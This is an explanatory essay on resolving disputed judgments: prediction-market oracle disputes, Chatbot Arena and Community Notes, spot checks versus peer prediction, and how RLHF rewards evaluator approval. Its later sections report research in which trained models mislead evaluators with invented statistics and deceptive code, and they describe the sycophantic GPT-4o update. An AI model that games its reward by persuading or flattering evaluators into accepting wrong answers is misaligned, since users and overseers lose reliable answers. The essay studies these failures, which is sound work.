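Many disputes are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. Badly written rules also seem to contribute to disputes. In Mahrous's data, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source for the answer as for markets that used an automatic data feed, after adjusting for other differences.

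### Three disputed markets

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Ukraine hadn't agreed, but someone proposed settling the market as Yes, others challenged the proposal, and the vote upheld it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames a large token holder who cast many of the Yes votes. Polymarket acknowledged the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page describes a holder who built up more than 1.3 million tokens to attack a Ukraine market, probably this one, though nobody appeared to have made much money.

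The second dispute was more about the rules than the facts. Traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a great deal of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. A filing published after the deadline showed that the company had sold 32 bitcoin before the deadline. Polymarket posted a late clarification of the rules, and UMA's voters chose No. Cross, in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, puts the market at $175.2 million and reports one trader's claim to have lost half a million dollars. Polymarket asks voters to take its clarifications into account. A clarification also gives every voter the same hint about how the others will vote, so it can strongly influence even voters who think it is wrong.

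In the largest of the three, people bet on whether there would be a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran by 15 June 2026. The two governments announced a memorandum before the deadline. It declared a permanent end to military operations but gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, and Trump didn't sign it until 17 June. That day he said that if he didn't like it, the United States would go back to shooting. According to Ynetnews, people had traded $177 million on the 15 June contract and $479 million across all the dates.

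UMA's voters chose Yes. Omer Aganihu, one of the losing bettors, found that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the voting power and that all seven voted Yes. He concluded that they had in effect decided the market. But The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that, with voting still under way, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes. If that share held to the end, Yes also received about 98% of the voting power outside the seven and would have won without them.

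A 99% vote doesn't show that Yes was correct. The answer could have been obvious, but voters could also have all foreseen the same majority and wanted to be in it. CoinDesk recalls an earlier market on whether Barron Trump was involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT. Nearly all of UMA's voters voted that he wasn't, and Polymarket then said they were wrong.

Traders can buy and sell until a market finally resolves, so during a dispute the price is a forecast of the vote. Another bettor in the Ynetnews report, identified only as B., could have sold and saved 80% of the money when the market turned towards Yes. B. held on, believing that no permanent peace agreement was coming, and lost 100,000 shekels. B. may well have been right about the agreement, but the payout depended on how UMA's voters judged it.

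### Voters with bets

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

Barron's (2026) found a much higher rate. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA had settled by vote over four months, 36 had voters with active bets, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. This is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence of corruption than it seems, because someone who honestly thinks the answer is No will bet on No and vote No. Better evidence would be voters who bought contracts after the answer was clear, or who changed their reading of the rules after placing a bet.

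A prominent voter known as Scout lost his place in a UMA voters' group over allegations of manipulation. He admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on, and said the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He is partly right, because the people who know a market's rules best often have money in it, and few outsiders will spend an evening reading a treaty for a small voting reward.

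Polymarket and UMA have changed who may propose answers, but not who may vote. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes how, after a governance vote in August 2025, they restricted proposals to a list of approved, experienced proposers. This should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't address large holders or voters with bets on the outcome. The disputes over Strategy and Iran came after the change. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March 2026 and said fixes were coming. CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* says that Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, has since paused its promised reforms.

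Liu, Yang and colleagues propose a deeper change, in which voters would put up a stake at least as large as the gain from a wrong result. Anyone could pay to send a suspicious vote to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of those who had voted wrongly. In simulations on past Polymarket data, 99% of the markets that attracted enough stake needed no more than about $120 in voter rewards under the middle assumption about costs. The design seems sensible, but its security comes from the reviewer, so it no longer relies on voting alone to produce honest results.

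### Markets on the best AI model

Polymarket's markets on the "best AI model" depend on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, who choose between anonymous answers to their own prompts. The site turns these votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. A 10-point lead, which means winning about 51% of the time, is enough to decide a market.

Nobody pays these visitors for matching the majority, so they have no reason to guess what others will say. Their votes measure which answers they prefer on their own prompts, and the preferred answer isn't always correct. When Chiang and colleagues, who built the site, checked a sample of votes in 2024, experts agreed with the visitors 72% to 83% of the time, and with each other only slightly more often. Visitors also favour long, neatly formatted answers. The site introduced a statistical correction for this, which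 changes some rankings, so a market's outcome can depend on which version of the leaderboard its rules specify.

In the best-known criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, until new votes corrected it. Llama 4 also briefly reached second place with a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower.

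Betting creates another problem by giving outsiders a reason to vote. Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could usually identify which model wrote an anonymous answer, and estimated in simulations that roughly a thousand votes could change a model's ranking. The site has since added defences, but a trader with a large bet on a close race would still have a motive to manipulate the vote.

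### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide. X instead shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, when its name was Birdwatch. The system predicts each rating as

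average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

X estimates all of these terms from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. The last term captures the support a note gets because it suits one side. In the basic version, X shows the note if the helpfulness term, which measures the remaining support, reaches about 0.40.

Suppose the average rating is 0.4, the raters are equally generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If both camps rate a note 0.9, its helpfulness is 0.5 and X shows it. Now suppose 90 people from one camp give another note 1, and 10 people from the other give it 0. Its plain average is also 0.9. But the equation fits these ratings with a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.1, so the note stays hidden. (The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero and has gained several extra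 checks.)

X also scores raters, partly by how often their ratings matched a note's later status, and gives no weight in the final calculation to those who match too rarely. This resembles UMA's reward for voting with the majority, but raters have less to gain from guessing the outcome because no money is involved and only notes that end up as helpful or unhelpful count. A true note that one camp rejects usually gets neither status, so supporting it doesn't lower a rater's score.

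The notes that X does show seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the subject researchers have checked most carefully. Allen and colleagues examined 205 vaccine notes in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable test because good sources are easy to find. The rule would not stop X from showing a false note that both camps believed.

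The drawback is that many accurate notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has been in a legal fight with X, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X had not shown those notes to all users on 209 of the posts, or 74%.

Polymarket couldn't easily adopt the same rule. People who bet on Yes and people who bet on No have opposite interests, so they would seldom agree on a close question. X can leave a note without a status indefinitely, but a market has to pay someone, so Polymarket would often have to split the money equally, as it already does in the rare cases where neither answer applies.

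## Can a few careful evaluations keep many quick forecasts honest?

Polymarket and X settle questions with large numbers of quick opinions. An organiser who can carry out a few careful evaluations can instead ask many people or AI models to forecast what a slow, expensive evaluation of each item would conclude. The organiser then does that evaluation on a small random sample of items, as *spot checks*. Nobody knows in advance which items the organiser will pick, so forecasters have a reason to forecast all of them well.

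### Checking five claims in a hundred

Suppose Ines forecasts a reviewer's verdicts on 100 claims, and each verdict takes the reviewer 45 minutes. The reviewer would need 75 hours to evaluate all of the claims, but less than four hours to evaluate five.

To give Ines the same reason to work on each claim, the organiser multiplies the score on every checked claim by 1/r, where r is the fraction checked. A claim that would have earned her S now earns S/r with probability r and nothing otherwise, so she still expects

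r × (S / r) = S.

If five forecasts in 100 are checked, the score for each checked forecast is multiplied by 20. This keeps the expected reward for every possible report the same, so a proper scoring rule remains proper.

Her actual pay becomes much less predictable. Suppose the organiser pays $1 for each verdict she gets right, and she would get 80 of the 100 right. Full evaluation pays her exactly $80. Five checks at $20 each also pay $80 on average, but she has a 32% chance of getting $100 and a 26% chance of getting $60 or less. With one check at $100, she would get either $100 or nothing.

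For a single claim, the variance of the reward is S²(1/r − 1), or 19S² when r is 5%. If the organiser checks each claim independently with a 5% chance, these variances add up and the standard deviation of Ines's pay is $39. If the organiser checks exactly five, it is $17.50, because the number of checks no longer varies. Larger batches help even more. With 250 checks on 5,000 claims, the standard deviation falls from 22% of her average pay to 3%, although the organiser still checks one claim in 20.

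A multiplier of 20 also makes it less safe to assume that forecasters are neutral about risk. Someone who dislikes risk can make their pay steadier by moving every forecast towards 0.5. Large penalties are also hard to collect. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 1% to something that turns out true loses 4.6 points, or 92 after multiplying.

The organiser should pick the sample after the forecasts are in, using a method that the forecasters trust. Important claims can have a higher chance of being checked, as long as the multiplier for each claim is one divided by that claim's chance of being checked.

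### Forecasting a later verdict

Michael Abramowicz, an American law professor, developed the idea for government and business in his book *Predictocracy* (2007). A regulator could run a market today on how an evaluator will rate a proposed rule years from now, when its costs and benefits are clearer. Only a few rules, chosen at random, would need to be evaluated.

Abramowicz also wanted to pick the evaluator at random from a pool. Traders then have little reason to study one person's quirks, and lobbyists don't know whom to lobby. If four of five evaluators would rate a rule 0.7 and the fifth would rate it 0.2, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average rating, 0.6. Averaging cancels opposite biases, but not a bias that most of the pool shares.

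In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, described a general version called *prediction-augmented evaluation*. He was interested in using it for research papers, risk estimates, the value of projects, and important actions by AI systems. People would make the forecasts at first, and AI systems could take over later.

An organiser with a fixed budget has to divide it between forecasters and evaluators. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen suspects that organisers can spend little on the evaluators. Omar's earlier example gives this some support. He reported his honest 0.80 to a reviewer who had read his check and added only weak evidence of her own, but 0.743 to a much better-informed reviewer who hadn't read it. So an evaluator who mostly weighs what the forecasters have found can still keep them honest, though she will also tend to repeat any mistake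 they all made.

### The 2019 trial

Gooen helped run the trial in which forecasters predicted Elizabeth Van Nostrand's verdicts on claims about the Industrial Revolution. According to a companion post, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the organisers wanted more *generalist research*. This means judging claims across many fields without specialist knowledge, for instance to decide on grants.

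Van Nostrand first spent three minutes on each of the ten claims and wrote down her own estimate. She and the forecasters gave whole distributions instead of single probabilities. She then drew eight of the ten claims at random and researched them for six hours in total.

The organisers gave the judge the forecasters' sources and arguments but removed their probabilities and overall opinions, since forecasters may exaggerate if she sees their forecasts and hedge if she lacks their evidence. After reaching her verdicts, she could read everything and change her mind, but she never did. This arrangement seems a good compromise, although a forecaster could still influence her by choosing which sources to mention.

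The main group had 19 forecasters, mostly people interested in forecasting. According to *Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, their average forecast got a log score of about −0.5, where zero is perfect. With base-2 logarithms, that is roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, which is like giving it 5%.

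Part of this gap may come from averaging forecasts rather than from knowledge of history. Averaging two or three people's distributions produces a wider one, and the log score penalises narrow distributions that miss. The organisers suggest that most of the forecasters' value may have come from this extra uncertainty.

After the main trial had finished, the organisers added a second group, from an online platform for small paid tasks. This group also scored about −4, and its central estimates were further from Van Nostrand's verdicts than her own three-minute guesses had been. But its members put in less effort and didn't know who the judge was, so they had little chance of predicting her opinions.

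Forecasts from the main group cost an estimated 120% as much per claim as asking Van Nostrand directly, without counting the organisers' time. Forecasting ten claims therefore cost as much as 12 evaluations, and she then did eight evaluations as well, bringing the total to the cost of 20. Having her evaluate all ten claims instead would have cost half as much. Having her evaluate fewer claims wouldn't solve the problem, because the forecasts alone cost more than the evaluations they were supposed to replace.

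Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If each of the 19 forecasters cost the same, two would cost about 13% as much as an evaluation. Evaluating 5% of the claims as a check would bring the total to about 18% of the cost of evaluating them all. Two people picked at random might do worse, though, because the person who forecast first on most claims was also one of the best, and later forecasters could see the group's average.

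The trial also tested whether the judge was consistent. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and judged them again. Her verdicts were highly consistent. That makes them easier to forecast but doesn't show they were correct, because a judge with a fixed bias would also be consistent.

The trial showed that interested amateurs can predict a careful researcher's evaluations fairly well. It hardly tested whether a few evaluations are enough, because she evaluated 80% of the claims. Even with that many evaluated, the first payment scheme was so harsh that the organisers doubled the payments after seeing the results. *Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* notes that if forecasters predicted more claims than she could evaluate, rewards would have to rise in proportion, which would make the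 pay even more uneven.

### Can AI models predict careful judgments?

Forecasts from an AI model could be nearly free. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues aimed to train a program on many fast judgments and a few slow ones, so that it could predict slow ones. They collected 25,174 judgments from more than 800 people, who had varying amounts of time to think about each question. Some questions asked for rough numerical estimates, and others asked whether political statements were true.

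The people who ran the project were disappointed with it, and reported that their dataset had serious limitations and that testing the idea properly would require a better one. Such a dataset is useful only if thinking longer changes people's answers in ways a program could predict. Otherwise the program might as well repeat the fast answer. Many of the methods available at the time also looked for patterns in people's ratings, much as a film site does to recommend films. Current language models can read the statement, do the calculation and look for sources, so the 2018 results are a poor guide to what they can do.

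A newer test suggests that some careful judgments are still hard to predict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each proposal. They first rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

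Researchers often disagreed with each other. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched that of researchers from the other pair only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. To find pairs of answers with a clear favourite, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the ratings. That left 92 pairs of answers, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

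In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. In 23%, people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A slower evaluation can correct a misreading, but it may never settle a difference in values, so a forecaster would have to know who the evaluator was.

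Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so most of the scores could have come from guessing. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it used little reasoning, but extra reasoning didn't reliably help the other models.

In principle, a model could beat the human figure of 77%. Suppose researchers all share a view, but each occasionally makes an independent mistake in reporting it. If each reports it correctly with probability a, two researchers will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.77 gives a ≈ 0.87, so a model that always gave the shared view would match the chosen answers about 87% of the time.

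Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, even though their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question improved the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

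Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. *TASTE* couldn't show whether the models or the researchers had better judgment, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

The researchers also made their judgments fairly quickly, spending about ten minutes per proposal on reading and discussion, by one commenter's calculation. In the replies to *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals, since researchers working alone barely agreed with each other.

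Models do much better when experiments settle the answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Sherburn scored them by how much computing they needed to match the best human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

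The two tests measure different skills, since the problems in *TasteVal* were fixed in advance, while the researchers in *TASTE* were partly judging which problems mattered. But the contrast is a reason to be wary of using opinion-based scores to assess a model's research judgment. A low score can mean that the model lacks judgment or that its priorities differ from the judges'.

### Using the sample to correct the rest

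Even mediocre forecasts can save work if the organiser needs an average rating rather than a rating for each item. Suppose a model forecasts ratings for 1,000 proposals, and the forecasts average 0.70. Careful evaluators then rate 50 proposals chosen at random, and their ratings average 0.08 lower than the forecasts for those same proposals. The corrected estimate of the average for all 1,000 is 0.62.

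The precision of this estimate depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. If the evaluators' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, an average of 50 ratings alone has a typical error of 0.042. If the gaps between forecasts and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.10, the corrected estimate using the same 50 ratings has a typical error of about 0.014. Reaching that precision from ratings alone would take around 450 evaluations.

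Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. *AutoEval Done Right* applies it to evaluating AI systems, including comparing language models on Chatbot Arena, and reports more accurate estimates with narrower margins of error. If the sample is random, the correction removes the model's average bias, whatever its cause. It doesn't show which of the 950 unchecked forecasts are wrong, and any bias the evaluators have stays in the estimate.

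### Should the unchecked work be scored by agreement?

When an organiser checks only some of people's work, they can pay a flat amount for the rest or use peer prediction, which compares people's answers with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer prediction makes things worse, even though it seems to make better use of the data.

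Take Ines and Omar again, who are each right about 80% of the time if they read a paper, but could simply go by its length, which has nothing to do with quality. Suppose that reading a paper costs Ines effort worth 0.03 points, and that a checked review earns 1 point if it matches the verdict of a trusted reviewer who is always right. Reading raises her expected score on a check from 0.5 to 0.8. If unchecked papers earn flat pay, she will read when

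0.3r ≥ 0.03,

so the organiser needs to check 10% of the papers. It makes no difference what Omar does.

Now suppose the organiser scores unchecked papers by agreement minus chance. As before, each of them expects 0.18 per paper if they both read, but 0.50 if they both go by length. Reading pays at least as well as going by length only when

0.8r + 0.18(1 − r) − 0.03 ≥ 0.5.

The organiser then has to check at least 56% of the papers. Reducing the payment for agreement lowers this figure, but it falls to 10% only when the payment is zero.

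Gao and colleagues' general argument is similar. If a peer prediction method pays people at least as much for following a shared signal that takes little effort to get as for honest work, it weakens the incentive the spot checks create, and the organiser needs more spot checks than with flat pay. They prove this for all the applicable methods they knew of.

In the basic model, they assume that everyone sees the same signal without effort and that it carries no information about quality, although they say the results extend to less extreme cases. They also assume that the organiser doesn't know the statistics of people's evidence in advance, and that the trusted reviewers can make random mistakes but aren't biased. In the example, using a trusted reviewer who is right only 90% of the time raises the required rate of checks from 10% to 12.5%.

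The most demanding assumption is that honesty should earn everyone at least as much as any other arrangement they could settle on. If Ines expects Omar to be honest, agreement minus chance gives her 0.18 for an effort worth 0.03, and the organiser needs no spot checks. The organiser needs the 56% spot-check rate only to make sure that the two of them don't both switch to length.

Whether people would switch depends on the setting. Strangers who each review a few papers might not think of using length. But the players in the Halloween game learned to coordinate within 20 rounds without talking, and workers who use the same chatbot coordinate without trying. In those cases, flat pay with spot checks is safer. Gao and colleagues report that it worked well for three years in a large university class where students graded each other's work and teaching assistants did the spot checks.

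In 2015, de Alfaro and colleagues proposed another arrangement, which combines the two methods. They place students in a tree, check the top layer against trusted grades, and use peer prediction for the layers below. If the students at the top have enough reason to be honest, so do those directly below them, and so on down the tree. Honesty is then the only equilibrium. But the proof requires students to know which layer they are in, and those at the top are treated differently from everyone else.

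### How much checking is peer prediction worth?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues address this dispute in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024). Earlier researchers had compared spot checks and peer prediction using at least three measures and reached contradictory conclusions. Xu and colleagues show that two of the measures are the same in some settings, and they explain why the third gives different answers. They then propose a common unit, *spot-check equivalence*, which is the share of items an organiser would have to check to motivate people as well as a given peer prediction method does.

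A rough measure of Ines's motive to read the papers is her gain from reading divided by the standard deviation of her pay, because unpredictable pay is a weaker motive. If Omar is honest, agreement minus chance gives a ratio of 0.18/0.68, or 0.26 per paper. If the organiser instead pays 1 point when a checked review matches the trusted verdict, deducts 1 point when it doesn't, and pays nothing for unchecked papers, the organiser must check 18% of the papers to reach the same ratio. By this measure, agreement minus chance motivates Ines about as much as 18 careful evaluations for every 100 papers.

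This is consistent with the 56%. The lower figure is how much checking peer prediction can replace when other people are honest, and the higher one is how much checking it takes to stop everyone from becoming dishonest together. An organiser who can't manage 18 checks in 100 but has good reason to think that reviewers work independently may do better with peer prediction.

### Do the scores pick out good work?

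A payment method can give everyone a reason to work hard and still not give the best scores to the people who did the best work. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck introduced the term *measurement integrity* for how well people's scores track the quality of their work. It matters most when the scores have consequences of their own, such as counting towards a student's grade or helping an organiser decide whom to hire again.

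Suppose two honest reviewers judge the same 100 papers, half of them good. One is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, with independent errors. This is roughly how often the better reviewer finishes strictly ahead, where Omar is still right 80% of the time:

| How the organiser scores them | Better reviewer finishes ahead |
|---|---|
| Trusted verdicts on 5 papers | 66% |
| Trusted verdicts on 25 papers | 95% |
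| Plain agreement with Omar on all 100 | 98% |
| Agreement with Omar minus chance on all 100 | 90% |

With five checks, the two reviewers tie 24% of the time, and the worse one wins 10% of the time. So five checks can be enough to keep people honest on average, but they are a poor way to choose between two individuals. Comparing all 100 reviews with those of an imperfect peer works better, because luck averages out over more reviews.

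Plain agreement also does better here than agreement minus chance, since subtracting the second comparison adds noise. But plain agreement gives reviewers the maximum score for calling every paper good without reading it. Burrell and Schoenebeck found the same conflict when they tested many methods on simulated and real peer grading. Most of the methods did badly on measurement integrity, and those that did best on it were highly vulnerable to strategic answers. In some cases, adding a realistic statistical model of how people grade improved both measurement integrity and resistance to strategic answers.

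## What does an AI system learn when it is rewarded for an evaluator's judgment?

Ines and Omar reviewed papers that other people had written, but an AI system trained on people's ratings writes the answers they rate. It can earn a better rating by being right or by making a wrong answer look better to the evaluator.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). First, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

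The reward model gives each answer a number r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins 88%. Chatbot Arena's ratings follow the same curve on a different scale.

Developers use the log score to train the reward model to predict evaluators' choices, so it is an ordinary forecaster whose reference opinion is an evaluator's choice. With enough data, it should predict those choices about as well as anyone can, but its outputs reflect the truth only to the extent that the evaluators' judgments do.

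The chatbot's training has a different aim. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard objective, which is the highest possible average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training achieves this perfectly, the chance of each answer becomes proportional to

(original chance) × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the developers push for reward. At β = 0, nothing changes.

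### When persuasion pays

Suppose evaluators approve 80% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 85% of persuasive wrong ones. Before training, 50% of the chatbot's answers are correct, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are persuasive but wrong. If an answer's reward is its chance of approval, the formula gives these results:

| Pressure (β) | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Approved |
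|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 58% |
| 10 | 85% | 1% | 14% | 80% |
| 50 | 45% | 0% | 55% | 83% |
| 100 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 85% |

At first, training mostly removes plainly wrong answers, as the developers want. After that, the only way to gain approval is to replace correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. Approval rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only approval won't notice the problem.

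If the evaluators get more time or better tools and approve only 75% of the persuasive wrong answers, more than 99% of the chatbot's answers are correct at β = 50 or 100. The evaluators still miss most of the persuasive errors, but a correct answer is now more likely to be approved than a persuasive wrong one.

That fix works only where the chatbot can find the correct answer. On a question it can't solve, a persuasive error has a 75% chance of approval and a plain one has 30%, so the chatbot still gets more approval by being persuasive. Evaluators could make "I don't know" the better response by approving of it more than 75% of the time, but above 80%, the chatbot would get the most approval by never answering anything.

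### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained two models that were small for 2024. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they could run the programs on their own test cases.

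For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

| | Reading, ratings of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
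|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

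Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it backed them with invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own three to five tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of these, while the original model's usually failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% but did not fool the evaluator.

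The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between the reward and the truth caused the problem.

Wen and colleagues also report that evaluators became more confident in wrong answers, but this evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, their payments did not follow a proper scoring rule. Evaluators who claimed to be certain of their verdict on a program earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was not. Those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. An evaluator who was guessing could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty and $3 from claiming 75% confidence.

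Today's models are much stronger, so the exact percentages may not apply to them. A stronger model can find more correct answers, which makes persuasion less necessary, but it can also make wrong answers more convincing.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

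OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why a ChatGPT update became sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may also have increased sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed.

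The review before release also went wrong. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

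The user trial was a weak check on this problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. A more flattering model should have done well on both. The only independent warning was the testers' unease. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### How much of the flattery comes from ratings?

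Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added a sign that the user held a false belief, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

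They also had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with false beliefs on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others.

Evaluators can prefer agreement most of the time without causing this. While the pressure for reward is low, what matters under the Bradley–Terry formula is the average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that an agreeing answer beats a correction. Suppose an agreeing answer has a 60% chance of beating each of nine mediocre corrections, but only a 1% chance of beating a tenth, excellent one. The average is

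0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09.

Evaluators choose agreement over correction 54% of the time, but corrections receive a higher average reward. It may therefore be worth showing evaluators some very good corrections.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the chatbot's other behaviour as little as possible. They haven't tested this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. To use it, developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false, and on hard questions, knowing which beliefs are false is the original problem.

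Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training: learning from large amounts of text, imitating example answers, and learning from preferences between answers. The tests measured whether models dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. By the end of the imitation stage, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training.

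The biggest late increase came from a final stage of training that rewarded answers a program could verify, such as solutions to problems with known answers. OLMo 3, one of the three, agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after imitation, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after this final stage.

These findings are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. If rewards favour agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, preference training can make a model more sycophantic on some questions while leaving the average about the same. Yang and colleagues studied only models with at most eight billion parameters, so a large commercial chatbot that learns from its own users' ratings may behave differently.

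Part of the disagreement may be about measurement. A model that changes its answer when a user objects may give the user's opinion a lot of weight, or it may have held the answer weakly before the objection. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual tests don't distinguish these two causes, and that later stages of training mainly change how firmly a model holds its answers.

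### Exploiting the reward model

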